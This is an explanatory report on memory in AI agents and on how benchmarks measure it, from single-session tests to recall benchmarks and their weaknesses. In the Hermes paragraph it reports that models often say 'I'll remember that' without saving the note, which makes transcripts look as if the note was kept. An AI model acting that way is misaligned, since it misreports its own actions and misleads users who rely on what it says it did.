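# Testing AI agents' memory: what single-session benchmarks miss and what causally dependent sessions can show

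## Agents, sessions and memory systems

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, using tools or acting in an environment such as a website or a folder of code. People use agents to fix software, search the web and shop, and they often keep the same agent for weeks or months. An agent's memory is whatever lets it use something that came up in an earlier sitting. Interest in agent memory has grown quickly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 218 key papers on it from 2023 to 2025 for *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, and the count rose most steeply in the last quarter of 2025.

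Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to measure what agents can do. Most agent benchmarks score one task in one sitting. In a newer kind, later tasks depend on earlier ones. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one example, MemoryArena.

### What happens in a session

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that runs it in a loop. The software sends the model a task and a list of possible actions, and the model replies with one, such as a search for "camera lens". The software runs the search and sends back the results page, and the model picks its next action. The loop stops when the model takes an action that ends the task, such as buying a lens, or when it reaches a step limit.

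He and colleagues write the choice of action at step $t$ as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,\; o_{1:t-1},\; a_{1:t-1})$$

Here $s$ is the instruction, $o_{1:t-1}$ are the observations so far (the pages and messages that came back), $a_{1:t-1}$ are the actions so far, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives each possible next action a probability. Every choice therefore depends on the whole record of the run so far, which the software usually supplies to the agent at each step. The model also builds internal working states as it reads, but Huang and colleagues explain that these typically disappear at the end of a request.

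The context window is the text that a model can read at once. It has to hold the standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request and the history of the current session. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code mentions windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. A long run can exceed even these limits. Many agents then compact the history, meaning that a model replaces the older part with a summary and the run continues with less detail.

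A session is one continuous run of an agent, however long it lasts, after which the software clears the agent's working context. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, a documentation page for an agent called Hermes, a chat on a messaging service such as Telegram can run for weeks as a single session. The session survives a restart of the machine because the next message resumes the old context. But on the command line, each launch of Hermes starts a new session.

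When a session ends, the agent loses the pages it read, the options it rejected, its reasons for rejecting them, and anything the user mentioned. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Any effects on the outside world also last, so a parcel that was sent is still in the post and an edited file is still on the disk. But the next session starts with a fresh context, and unless something restores the earlier information, the agent has to act without it.

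### Writing and reading

A memory system is whatever carries information from one session to the next. It has a write step, which stores something from a session, and a read step, which places some of the stored material in the context of a later session. He and colleagues call the two operations "update" and "retrieve". With $M$ for the store, their description of a session comes to this:

$$m_t = \text{Retrieve}(M,\; s,\; o_{1:t-1},\; a_{1:t-1})$$
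$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,\; o_{1:t-1},\; a_{1:t-1},\; m_t)$$
$$M \leftarrow \text{Update}(M,\; (o_{1:T},\; a_{1:T}))$$

At each step, the agent receives retrieved material, $m_t$, and uses it to choose an action. After the last step, $T$, the system updates the store, $M$, with the record of the session, and the next session starts from the updated store. Here the system writes to memory only once per session, but many working products let the agent call a tool to save a note at any point.

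A fact from an earlier session can inform a later action only if the write step stores it and the read step retrieves it. If the read step misses it, the fact can stay in the store indefinitely without affecting what the agent does. Even when both steps work, the agent can still ignore or misread the fact.

Developers could instead train the model further to store new information in its weights. Huang and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and can overwrite or distort what the model already learned. Most of the systems relevant to this report keep the information outside the model, where entries are easy to add or delete.

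### One camera, three designs

Suppose a user asked a shopping agent last week to buy a camera body, and the agent chose one with Nikon's Z mount, the fitting that connects the lens to the camera. This week the user opens a new session and writes, "Buy a portrait lens for my camera, under $600." (This case builds on an example in He and colleagues.) The request does not name the mount, and a lens for a different mount will not attach properly. Assume the agent cannot open an order history on the shop's website. It then needs information from last week's session, and there are three common ways to supply it.

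The simplest memory system replays the full history. The write step appends last week's session, word for word, to a growing record, and the read step pastes the entire record in front of the new request. The record is certain to include the mount, perhaps in a specification table that the agent opened just before paying, but the agent still has to notice it among all the other cameras it looked at. The record can also grow too long. In the shopping tasks that He and colleagues built, each a series of six related purchases, the record of one task averages about 41,500 tokens. A 200,000-token context window would overflow during the fifth task, and part of the record would have to be dropped.

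A retrieval system stores the same history but reads back only small parts of it. The write step cuts last week's session into passages and indexes them. The read step takes a query, such as "lens for my camera", and returns the few passages that match it best. Some systems match on shared words. Others use embeddings, where a model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the system picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This keeps the context short however large the store becomes, but the passages that match best may not be the ones the agent needs. A search for "lens" might well return a lens kit that the agent considered last week and turned down, while the line that names the mount of the camera it bought is not retrieved. Huang and colleagues warn that irrelevant results like these add noise and can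 make the agent less useful.

The third design has a model condense the session into notes. After last week's purchase, the write step might produce the single line "Bought a mirrorless camera body, Nikon Z mount; user shoots mostly portraits." The read step loads the notes, or searches them if there are many. That line takes little space, and in this case it is all the agent needs. But the model has to choose what to keep before the next request arrives, so it may leave out something the agent needs later. If it had written "Bought a black mirrorless camera for $900", no later search of the notes could recover the mount.

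Real systems often mix these designs, for example by keeping short notes alongside a searchable archive of the raw sessions. Some also add structure to the store, such as a graph in which the camera and the mount are separate entries joined by a labelled link that a query can follow.

### Where agents keep their memory in 2026

Agent software now commonly includes built-in memory. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents that accumulate files, memories, skills and session histories over days and months. Several widely used agents keep the core of their memory in a handful of text files that people can open and edit.

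Claude Code has two kinds of memory. The user writes instruction files named CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The agent also writes notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, about the user's preferences, corrections, ongoing work and where to look things up. Each project's notes are stored in a folder on the user's machine. A new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is shorter, and the agent opens the more detailed files when it needs them. The difference between the two kinds matters for testing memory because, with a CLAUDE.md file, a person may already have done the hardest part of the write step, deciding what is worth keeping.

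Hermes has much tighter limits. It keeps one file of notes with at most 2,200 characters and a user profile with at most 1,375, which together come to about 1,300 tokens. Both load only when a session starts, so a note saved during one session doesn't appear in the agent's standing instructions until the next. Past sessions go into a database that the agent can search by keyword. Nous Research says the complaint it hears most often is that the agent promises to remember something but doesn't recall it in the next session. In the large majority of cases, the model wrote a sentence such as "I'll remember that", which makes the transcript read as if the note was saved, but never called the tool that saves it.

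OpenClaw, another personal agent, keeps a long-term file and a set of dated daily notes. A tool can search them by meaning as well as by exact words. A background process, which the developers call dreaming, merges selected material from the daily notes into the long-term file. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk." OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar layer for the coding agent Codex, which carries preferences, project conventions and known pitfalls from earlier threads into later ones. Users switch it on in the settings, and OpenAI advises teams to use their ordinary documentation for rules that must always apply.

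### How a benchmark tests an agent

A typical agent benchmark has four parts. The task is an instruction in ordinary language. The environment is where the agent acts, usually a simulated or self-hosted copy of something real. A reset returns the environment to a known starting state, so every agent faces the same problem. An automatic check determines whether the agent succeeded. Three older benchmarks show how this works, and later work still builds on them.

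Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 shopping instructions. One of them asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The agent can type a search or click a button, and the episode ends when it clicks "Buy". The program then computes a reward between 0 and 1:

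$$r = k \cdot \frac{m_a + m_o + p}{n_a + n_o + 1}$$

Here $n_a$ and $n_o$ are the numbers of attributes and options that the instruction asks for, and $m_a$ and $m_o$ count how many of them the purchased product has. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $k$ lowers the reward when the product is of the wrong kind. The sneaker instruction has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with hard soles for 70 dollars meets three of the four requirements and earns 0.75. Only a reward of 1 counts as a success.

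The next instruction begins a new episode. Yao and colleagues list long-term memory among the challenges of their benchmark, but they mean comparing items and going back to earlier pages within a single shopping trip.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) covers more kinds of website. It provides working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing a store's content, with 812 tasks to carry out on them. Some tasks require an answer in words, which the benchmark compares with a reference answer, either literally or, where the wording can vary, with the help of a language model. Other tasks require the agent to change something, and a program inspects the site afterwards. For example, if the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program checks that the latest post is in the right section and contains the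 right words.

Because such tasks alter the site, Zhou and colleagues packaged each website and its data in a container, a self-contained copy that a tester can delete and start afresh. The reset takes between a few seconds and a minute. Tasks that only read from the site may not need one. The shopping account comes with more than 35 past orders, and one task asks when the user last bought shampoo. The agent can answer this without any memory of earlier sessions by opening the order history during the current one.

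*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can fix reported issues in software. Its creators started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the project's code, and has to produce a patch, a list of edits to the files. A patch counts only if all the tests pass once it is applied. These include the tests that used to fail and a median of 51 others that check that existing features still work. In the original experiments, a search program chose which files the model saw, and the model wrote its patch in one go. Developers have since given agents the same issues and let them open files and run code themselves.

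Each issue in SWE-bench has its own snapshot of the project, taken from before the human developers fixed that issue. Two issues may come from the same project, months apart. An agent working on the later one starts from code that includes the developers' fixes up to that point and none of the agent's own.

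## Why a single-session score says nothing about memory across sessions

When an agent moves from one SWE-bench issue to the next, it can lose everything it learned about the project and still get full marks. The same goes for WebShop, WebArena and most other agent benchmarks. The argument has four steps:

1. Everything the agent needs for a task is in the prompt, in the environment or in the history of the current session.
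2. The tester resets the environment between tasks, and no task depends on another.
3. An agent that forgets everything between sessions can therefore score as high as one that remembers.
4. So nobody can tell the two agents apart from the score.

The notation for memory systems makes the third step more exact. Suppose the store $M$ is empty whenever a task starts, because the tester wiped it along with everything else. The read step then has nothing to return from earlier sessions, so the retrieved material $m_t$ is empty:

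$$\pi(\cdot \mid s,\; o_{1:t-1},\; a_{1:t-1},\; m_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid s,\; o_{1:t-1},\; a_{1:t-1},\; \varnothing)$$

Earlier sessions can influence the agent's choices only through $m_t$. If $m_t$ is empty, two agents built on the same model choose each action with the same probabilities, so their expected scores are equal. If the tester leaves the store in place, $m_t$ may contain material from earlier sessions, but by the first premise the agent does not need it.

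Single-session benchmarks are still useful for what they were built to measure. A high WebArena score is good evidence that an agent can navigate a website, and a high SWE-bench score is good evidence that it can repair code. Resetting the agent between tasks helps, because it rules out memory of earlier tasks as an explanation for a difference in scores. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much agents gain from written instructions called skills, reports its main results with memory switched off. If memory were on, repeated runs would not be interchangeable, and the testers could not credit an improvement to the skill alone. But such a score doesn't show how the agent will do next week, when the user comes back and expects it to know what happened.

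### Checking the premises

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) states that existing benchmarks evaluate agents within one session and ignore past actions and stated preferences. According to *MemU-Bench* (2026), tests of phone-operating agents treat each task as independent of the user's history. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) adds that in most evaluations that span several sessions, testers score each session without regard to what the agent remembered from the others. All three papers propose new ways of testing memory, so the researchers have a reason to find older tests lacking, and their claims are worth checking against the benchmarks themselves.

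Single-session benchmarks generally give the agent all the information it needs within the task. WebShop puts every requirement in the instruction, SWE-bench supplies the issue and the code, and a WebArena question about shampoo needs only the order history. If a task writer accidentally leaves out something essential, there is no earlier session in which the agent could have learned it, so an agent with an excellent memory is no better off than one with none. A model may also recognise well-known software from its training, but this helps both agents equally if they run on the same model.

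The second premise needs more care because resetting the website or the code is no longer enough when the agent's own software saves notes by default. *SkillBuffBench* gives every run a new session and temporary folder, and no two runs share history or cache directories. Its testers also switch off the agent's general memory or, where the software does not allow this, give the run an empty memory area. Afterwards they collect the results and write nothing back. A tester who skips these steps may unknowingly measure an agent with some memory of earlier tasks.

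Tasks can also be independent and still have a lot in common. WebArena's tasks take place on a handful of websites, and many SWE-bench issues come from the same project. An agent whose notes carried over between tasks could learn where WebArena's shopping site keeps its order history. In SWE-bench, an agent that took the issues out of order might already have seen the repair it is supposed to write, because later snapshots of a project contain the developers' earlier fixes.

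Leftover memory could therefore raise a score, so the third step depends on a proper reset. Leftover memory could also lower the score by filling the context with irrelevant material. *No Reset* (2026) runs up to 40 independent tasks in one session to find out which happens. Either way, a single total from an ordinary benchmark would not show memory's effect on the score.

### When one session outgrows the context window

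The argument looks weakest for long sessions. In He and colleagues' version, the history serves as the agent's working memory as long as it fits in the context window. Otherwise, the software has to compact it, and a fact from the start of the session survives only if the summary includes it. This amounts to writing and reading memory within a single session. An agent that does this badly will fail long tasks, so a benchmark with long enough sessions would seem to test memory.

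Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) built sessions of this kind in *CTXAgent* to test whether a model can decide for itself when to compact its history and what to keep. They needed sessions in which careless compaction would lower the score. Independent questions would not work, because if a single shell command is enough to answer each one, no evidence enters the context and compaction cannot change the score.

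Their sessions resemble one long chat in which a user works through many different jobs. A typical session has 101 to 115 turns, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. Thirty-four of the turns are programming exercises, each of which adds 3,000 to 7,000 tokens to the history. There are also six or seven scientific programming problems, taken from a benchmark called SciCode and split into steps. Later steps call functions that the agent wrote several turns earlier. Among these jobs, Busch and colleagues planted three kinds of item:

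- **Stated facts.** The user mentions something, and a later turn asks about it directly.
- **Short-lived observations.** The test program writes a random code to a file, asks the agent to print it, and deletes the file before the next turn. After that, only the conversation contains the code.
- **Standing rules.** The user asks, for example, for every reply to end with a certain line, and a program checks each later reply for it.

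Deleting the file matters, because otherwise the agent could simply open it again. The questions about facts and observations, called probes, come 3, 10, 25, 50 or 90 turns after the item, and up to 200 turns after it in one marathon session of 212 turns. The agent has to answer from memory, and the logs confirm that no agent used a tool on these turns. Busch and colleagues also recorded whether a compaction had taken place in between. They counted a compaction whenever the prompt shrank by more than 25 percent and by more than 10,000 tokens from one request to the next. Retention is then

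$$P(\text{correct} \mid d,\; c)$$

where $d$ is the distance in turns and $c$ says whether a compaction lay between the item and the probe.

Busch and colleagues tested seven models in their own harness (the software that runs the model in a loop) and also ran two of them in the established harnesses Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In the typical sessions, retention was 1.000 at every distance, with or without compaction. Across all the sessions in the harness comparison, the agents lost only one planted fact or observation, when OpenCode was running Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of harder tasks. They followed standing rules less reliably, in 74 to 99 percent of replies on the harder tasks, depending on the harness and model.

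This is a strong result, considering that Busch and colleagues cite other work in which side constraints survived compaction only about 17 percent of the time. But they acknowledge that a test every set-up passes can't rank the set-ups. Each set-up faced 64 probes of facts and observations in the typical sessions. If the probes are independent, 64 correct answers in a row are still compatible with a true error rate of over 4 percent. Scores differed more on the scientific programming steps. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 80 solvable steps with its full history in view and 77 when it managed its own context, while GPT-6 Astra passed 76 and 71, respectively. Those gaps may reflect lost detail, but three sessions per model are too few to be sure.

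So the objection is partly right. A long session can test whether information survives compaction if later turns depend on earlier ones. Busch and colleagues deliberately built their sessions this way, giving up the independence that the second premise describes. But they also started every session with a fresh process and configuration, so an agent could recall every planted item at turn 115, lose them all when the session closed, and still get a perfect score.

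### Phone tasks that need memory

Agents have done much worse on phone tasks. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 128 tasks for agents that operate Android apps by tapping and typing. It classes 115 of them (89.8 percent) as memory-intensive, meaning that the agent has to pick up specific pieces of information and use them many steps later. One task is to look up the rating, number of reviews and number of languages for six online courses, calculate a score for each, and open the winner's page. The paper counts six memory tasks (5.2 percent) among the 116 in AndroidWorld, an older phone benchmark. According to the paper, existing benchmarks usually put the key information in the instruction or require only a vague sense of what came before.

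Agent-S2 solved 54.3 percent of the tasks in AndroidWorld and 27.3 percent of those in MemGUI-Bench. GUI-Owl-7B, a small model, solved 66.4 percent of the first set and 6.2 percent of the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that serious memory deficits do not show up in standard benchmarks.

However, the two results differ in more than memory. Liu and colleagues ran Agent-S2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its AndroidWorld score comes from an earlier test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MemGUI-Bench tasks take 36.2 steps on average even when done perfectly, and 78.1 percent of them involve more than one app. The step limit is tight, at 1.4 times the ideal number of steps, plus one, so a task that needs 36 steps allows 51. Running out of steps accounts for 72.3 percent of all failures across the 11 agents tested. A later paper, *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), uses a looser limit of 2.5 times the ideal number, plus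 one, which would allow 91 steps for the same task. The scoring also adds some noise, because the language model that judged the runs missed a fifth of the successes that human reviewers identified in a validation set.

A comparison within MemGUI-Bench avoids some of these problems. The other 13 tasks make no special demand on memory, and Liu and colleagues use them as a baseline:

$$\text{MTPR} = \frac{SR_m}{SR_s}$$

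Here $SR_m$ is the success rate on memory-intensive tasks and $SR_s$ the success rate on the 13 standard ones. The ratio is 0.45 for Agent-S2 and 0.41 for M3A, another agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together with the published success rates and the task list, these ratios imply the following counts:

| Tasks | Number | Average ideal steps | Solved by Agent-S2 | Solved by M3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
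| Standard, one app | 13 | 10 | 7 (54%) | 9 (69%) |
| Memory-intensive, one app | 15 | 22 | 7 (47%) | 4 (27%) |
| Memory-intensive, two to four apps | 100 | 42 | 21 (21%) | 29 (29%) |

On the standard tasks, Agent-S2 does about as well as it did in AndroidWorld, which suggests that the new model, apps and judge did not cause the fall by themselves, though 13 tasks is a small sample. Agent-S2 does almost as well on memory-intensive tasks within one app, and its score drops only when the tasks involve several apps and about 40 steps. M3A's score drops as soon as the tasks need memory, and adding more apps makes no further difference. Even the one-app memory tasks are twice as long as the standard ones, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall from 54.3 to 27.3 percent is due to memory.

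Memory failures probably explain at least part of the fall. Only 22.6 percent of Agent-S2's failures were timeouts, and in most of the rest it had recalled only some of the information it needed. The clearest evidence comes from M3A, which normally works from short summaries of its earlier steps. When Liu and colleagues gave it the full history of the session instead, keeping the tasks and the underlying model the same, its success rate rose from 32.8 percent (42 tasks) to 51.6 percent (66 tasks).

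### Short-term and long-term memory in the same test

Liu and colleagues also reran the agents on a sample of 40 tasks with parts of their memory removed. M3A solved 13 tasks with the module that summarises earlier steps and 1 without it. Agent-S2 has both a short-term memory and a long-term memory, which stores tips from past successes and failures. It solved 11 tasks with both, 7 without the long-term memory and 2 without either. Liu and colleagues conclude that short-term memory is mandatory and long-term memory optional. Removing memory hardly changed the scores of two smaller models, but they had solved only two or three tasks with it.

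This is roughly what the four-step argument predicts for tasks that start and finish in one session. To compare six courses, an agent has to remember the first five, but it doesn't have to remember anything from last week. The drop from 11 tasks to 7 is less expected, since the figures are for first attempts. All of the net loss was among the easy tasks. MemGUI-Bench consists of 64 pairs of similar tasks, which agents work through in sequence, so Agent-S2 may have learned something from one task in a pair that helped with the other. If so, the second premise did not fully hold. A difference of only four tasks could also be due to chance.

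Long-term memory should matter more when an agent gets several attempts. Liu and colleagues allowed up to three attempts per task, resetting the phone after each failure but letting the agent keep its lessons. They call the improvement cross-session learning. Agent-S2's score rose from 27.3 to 49.2 percent, and they credit its long-term memory with the 21.9-point gain. But two agents without long-term memory also improved, M3A from 32.8 to 47.7 percent and T3A from 22.7 to 42.2 percent. Much of the gain must therefore be available to any agent that tries again. In the 40-task sample, extra attempts let Agent-S2 complete seven more tasks with its long-term memory and three more without it, so the memory probably helped.

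Two other papers describe this part of MemGUI-Bench differently. A survey, *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), credits the benchmark with separating retention within a session from improvement across sessions, whereas *MemU-Bench* says that MemGUI-Bench confines memory to a single task. The second description fits the published scores better. A retry starts a new session, but the task is the same, and the agent can solve it without knowing anything about the failed attempt.

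### Choosing what to keep

Long sessions can show whether an agent remembers a price while it switches apps, or whether it still follows a rule from turn 5 at turn 95. These abilities matter in their own right, and an agent that lacks them is unlikely to do well over several sessions, because it may lose a fact before it can save it.

A long task usually doesn't require an agent to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the next task will be. In MemGUI-Bench, the instruction often specifies what to remember. One shopping task reads "For each, remember its star rating and price." Even without such a hint, the agent knows the goal from the first step and can judge each piece of information against it. The agent that bought the camera body last week couldn't do this, because nobody had asked for a lens yet.

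The sessions in *CTXAgent* come closer to this situation, because a model that compacts its history after one exercise does so before it receives the next request. But Busch and colleagues' own harness makes choosing what to keep easier by telling the model to preserve facts stated by the user and standing instructions, which are two of the three kinds of planted item. The other harnesses did about as well without those instructions, though Codex keeps the most recent user messages word for word when it compacts. A typical session also contains only 20 to 23 facts and observations, so a summary has room for all of them.

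Reading from memory is also easier within a session, because the summary made during compaction stays in the model's context and the agent doesn't have to look for it. In a new session, many memory systems first have to find the right note, and the only clue in the user's request may be a phrase like "my camera".

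## What recall questions and streams of unrelated tasks measure

Researchers have tested memory across sessions in two other ways, both older than MemoryArena. Some give a system a long record of past conversations and ask questions about it, which tests whether the system can produce a fact on request. Others give an agent existing tasks one after another and check whether it improves with practice.

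### How LoCoMo and LongMemEval are built

LoCoMo and LongMemEval are the best-known recall benchmarks. For LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) had language models write long conversations between two fictional people, each with a personality and a timeline of life events. Human annotators then corrected the conversations, which average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over up to 32 sessions. The system under test answers questions about each conversation. Some questions need a single fact, some combine several, and others ask when something happened or also require general knowledge. *EvalMem* (2026), which uses the benchmark, counts 1,986 questions on 10 conversations. Published scores usually leave out the 446 adversarial (trick) questions and cover the other 1,540.

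Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *LongMemEval* to be closer to how people use a chat assistant. Human experts wrote 500 questions about fictional users, starting from a model's suggestions, and broke each answer down into the statements that support it. A model then worked each statement into a chat about something else. For example, a user reveals that they have bought a car by asking for help with car insurance. The researchers mixed these evidence sessions with unrelated chats. The smaller version, LongMemEval-S, has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, while LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

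The questions test whether a system can recall a detail, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, account for a fact that has changed, and report that the history doesn't contain the answer. The system receives the sessions in order and gets the question only after the last one, so a system that keeps notes has to choose what to write down before it has the question. The long phone tasks in MemGUI-Bench rarely required this.

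### Scores in 2026

LongMemEval was hard when it came out. GPT-4o answered only 60.6 percent of the questions in LongMemEval-S correctly with the whole history in its context. By August 2026, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) had reported 95.6 percent for its own system and described both LongMemEval and LoCoMo as near-saturated. Mem0, a company that sells a memory system, reports 92.5 percent on LoCoMo and 94.4 percent on LongMemEval for its own product in *AI memory benchmarks in 2026*.

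Scores vary a lot between tests of the same product. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gives Mem0 59.4 percent on LongMemEval, 35 points below the company's figure. That test used a smaller answering model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning switched off, and possibly a different version of Mem0. Comparisons are more useful when every system uses the same answering model. *Mnemon* (2026) uses results from a comparison of this kind that covers 14 systems. MemOS did best, with 88.8 percent on LoCoMo and 89.2 percent on LongMemEval-S. No other system exceeded 83.5 percent on LoCoMo.

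Very simple methods also do well. In Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), an agent with a few search tools and the LoCoMo conversations in an ordinary file scored 74.0 percent, against the 68.5 percent that Mem0 had reported for its best variant at the time. Kumar's *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (2026) reports that agents that search their own raw logs reach the top scores on all the major memory benchmarks. In those tests, a background process that consolidated the logs added nothing for strong models. Letta builds agent software, as does Kumar's company, Hatchery, so both have an interest in the result. But if it holds, these benchmarks barely test the choice of what to keep, because a raw log keeps everything.

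### Wrong answers and a lenient judge

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* reports errors in the answers to 99 of the 1,540 questions, or 6.4 percent. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption reads "a red sports car". The car's model appears only in the search terms an annotator used to find the picture, and memory systems aren't given those terms. Another answer gives the wrong date for "last Saturday", and 24 answers attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

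A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.6 percent under a strict judge. Mem0's page lists a claimed score of 94.7 percent for Zep, a rival system, which is more than a perfect system should get. (It also cites a test by another competitor that put Zep at 75.1 percent.)

A bigger problem is that the language models that usually grade LoCoMo's free-form answers can accept vague, wrong ones. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question and had GPT-4o mini grade them using the prompts from published evaluations. It accepted 62.81 percent. It rejected about 89 percent of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers that contained none of the required details. A weak memory system tends to produce such vague answers because it finds the right conversation but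 misses the detail.

Suppose a system knows the answer to a share $x$ of the questions and answers the rest vaguely. If the judge accepts every correct answer, the expected score is

$$x + 0.628\,(1 - x)$$

A system that knew 80 percent of the answers would score about 92.6 percent, and one that knew half would score about 81 percent. These figures are close to a worst case, because real systems also make specific errors and some evaluations use a better judge. Even so, a difference of two or three points between systems on LoCoMo means little. LongMemEval's judge looks more reliable. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts more than 97 percent of the time, though they did not test it with answers designed to fool it.

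### Histories that fit in the context window

Penfield Labs makes a different objection, that LongMemEval-S tests the context window rather than memory. The benchmark's histories fit in the context windows of most current models, so the software can paste the whole history in front of the question.

This is full-history replay, the simplest kind of memory system, which doesn't have to select or search for anything. How well it works depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the software company Mastra scored 60.2 percent by this method and 84.2 percent with a system that condensed the history. In the tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full history scored 66.6 percent and the best memory system 65.6 percent. When pasting in the full history works as well as a memory system, a high score is weak evidence that the system can select the right information.

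Longer histories can fix this. LongMemEval-M is too long for a context window of 1 million tokens, and a newer recall benchmark called BEAM goes up to 10 million. past.dev's *Long-term memory API for AI agents*, another vendor's page, reports 92.1 percent on BEAM at 100,000 tokens and 85.0 percent at 10 million. Recall benchmarks can therefore properly test how a system writes to and searches its memory, though they still do so by asking questions.

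### The cue problem

A question makes it clear that someone wants a fact, and usually which one. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) gives the example "What messaging platform does the team use?" An agent asked this knows to look for a platform. If the user instead tells the agent to post an update in the team's channel, the request doesn't mention a platform, so the agent has to realise that it needs to look up which one the team uses.

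The same applies to the camera from last week. The question "Which lens mount does my camera have?" includes "mount", the word that a search needs, but the request "Buy a portrait lens for my camera, under $600" doesn't. An agent that knows little about cameras might never think to look up the mount, even though its notes contain the answer. Letta's account of its LoCoMo agent shows how a question can supply the search terms. Asked "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?", the agent can search for "Calvin motivation setbacks".

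For a task that the agent can't get right without a remembered fact, the chance of success is roughly

$$P(\text{correct action}) = p_{\text{store}} \cdot p_{\text{look}} \cdot p_{\text{find}} \cdot p_{\text{apply}}$$

where each factor is the probability of one step (storing the fact, looking for it, finding it and applying it), given that the earlier steps succeeded. A recall question pushes $p_{\text{look}}$ close to 1 and replaces the last step with something easier, stating the fact. Take an imaginary agent that stores 95 percent of the relevant facts and finds 95 percent of those when it searches. It would answer about 90 percent of recall questions correctly. If it thinks to look only half the time during a task, and applies what it finds 90 percent of the time, it will act correctly in about 41 percent of cases. Some memory systems search automatically before every request, so the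 agent doesn't have to decide to look. But then the system searches with the words of the instruction, and $p_{\text{find}}$ may fall instead.

Agents can also fail to act on facts that were retrieved correctly. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra, 2026) tested agents on tasks that required facts from earlier episodes. When a fact had changed and an embedding-based system retrieved the correct value, agents acted on it only 55 percent of the time. *MemoryArena* (He et al.) likewise reports that agents with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores do poorly on its tasks, although those tasks are also harder in ways unrelated to memory.

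Recall benchmarks can give the agent a weaker cue about what to remember while still requiring only a written answer. In some LongMemEval questions, the user asks for a recommendation, and the answer is graded on whether it fits what the user said earlier. Penfield Labs describes an extension of LoCoMo in which the user mentions adopting a rescue dog and later asks what kind of pet food to buy. The two messages have almost no words in common, so the system has to make the connection itself. Such questions are much more like the lens request than a question about Calvin is.

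### What recall questions are good for

If an agent can't say which mount the camera has when asked directly, it will probably buy the wrong lens, unless it finds the information elsewhere. A low recall score is therefore a useful warning. A high score rules out one cause of failure, but the agent can still fail for other reasons.

Recall tests are also useful for locating faults. When Wu, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same LongMemEval questions under two conditions, it answered 87.0 percent correctly when given only the evidence sessions and 60.6 percent when given the full history of LongMemEval-S. So 13 percent of its answers were wrong even without irrelevant sessions, and having to pick out the right sessions lowered accuracy by another 26 points. *EvalMem* attributes each wrong answer to a particular memory operation, most often retrieval.

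Many of the same checks would be slow and expensive to run with full tasks. A tester can load a history once and ask any number of questions in parallel, since answering one doesn't affect the others. A full task may take an agent 80 to 100 steps, one after another, and if the agent fails, the tester still has to find out why.

### Questions about an agent's actions

LoCoMo and LongMemEval consist of conversation, while an agent's history is mostly web pages, code, error messages and the results of commands. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests recall of this kind of material. It contains logs of agents browsing the web, fixing software, querying databases, playing games and doing other work. Annotators wrote 12 questions about each log, 2,496 in total, about what happened at a certain point, what had to be true before an action could work, how something changed, and the gist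 of a long stretch of the log. A program generated another 1,200 questions about logs from two simulated worlds. The system under test reads logs that other agents or experts produced, so it never has to act on what it remembers.

Most memory systems did worse than a model that read the whole log. With Qwen3-32B, reading the log scored 51.8 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for the best existing memory system and 21.0 percent for Mem0. Zhao and colleagues' own system scored 57.2 percent. They say the existing systems did poorly because their summaries drop details that matter in a log and because they rely on finding passages with similar wording.

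An experiment in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, separates the two faults. Zhao and colleagues first gave the model the log entries that contained the answer, and it got 46 percent of the questions right. They then replaced these entries with what each memory system had stored about them, and accuracy fell to 27 percent with MemoryBank and 37 percent with HippoRAG2. When the systems had to find the material themselves, accuracy was 26 percent with MemoryBank and 21 percent with HippoRAG2. Nearly all of MemoryBank's loss came from writing, whereas HippoRAG2 lost more when reading. Developers would want to know this difference, which they could not see from a task score alone.

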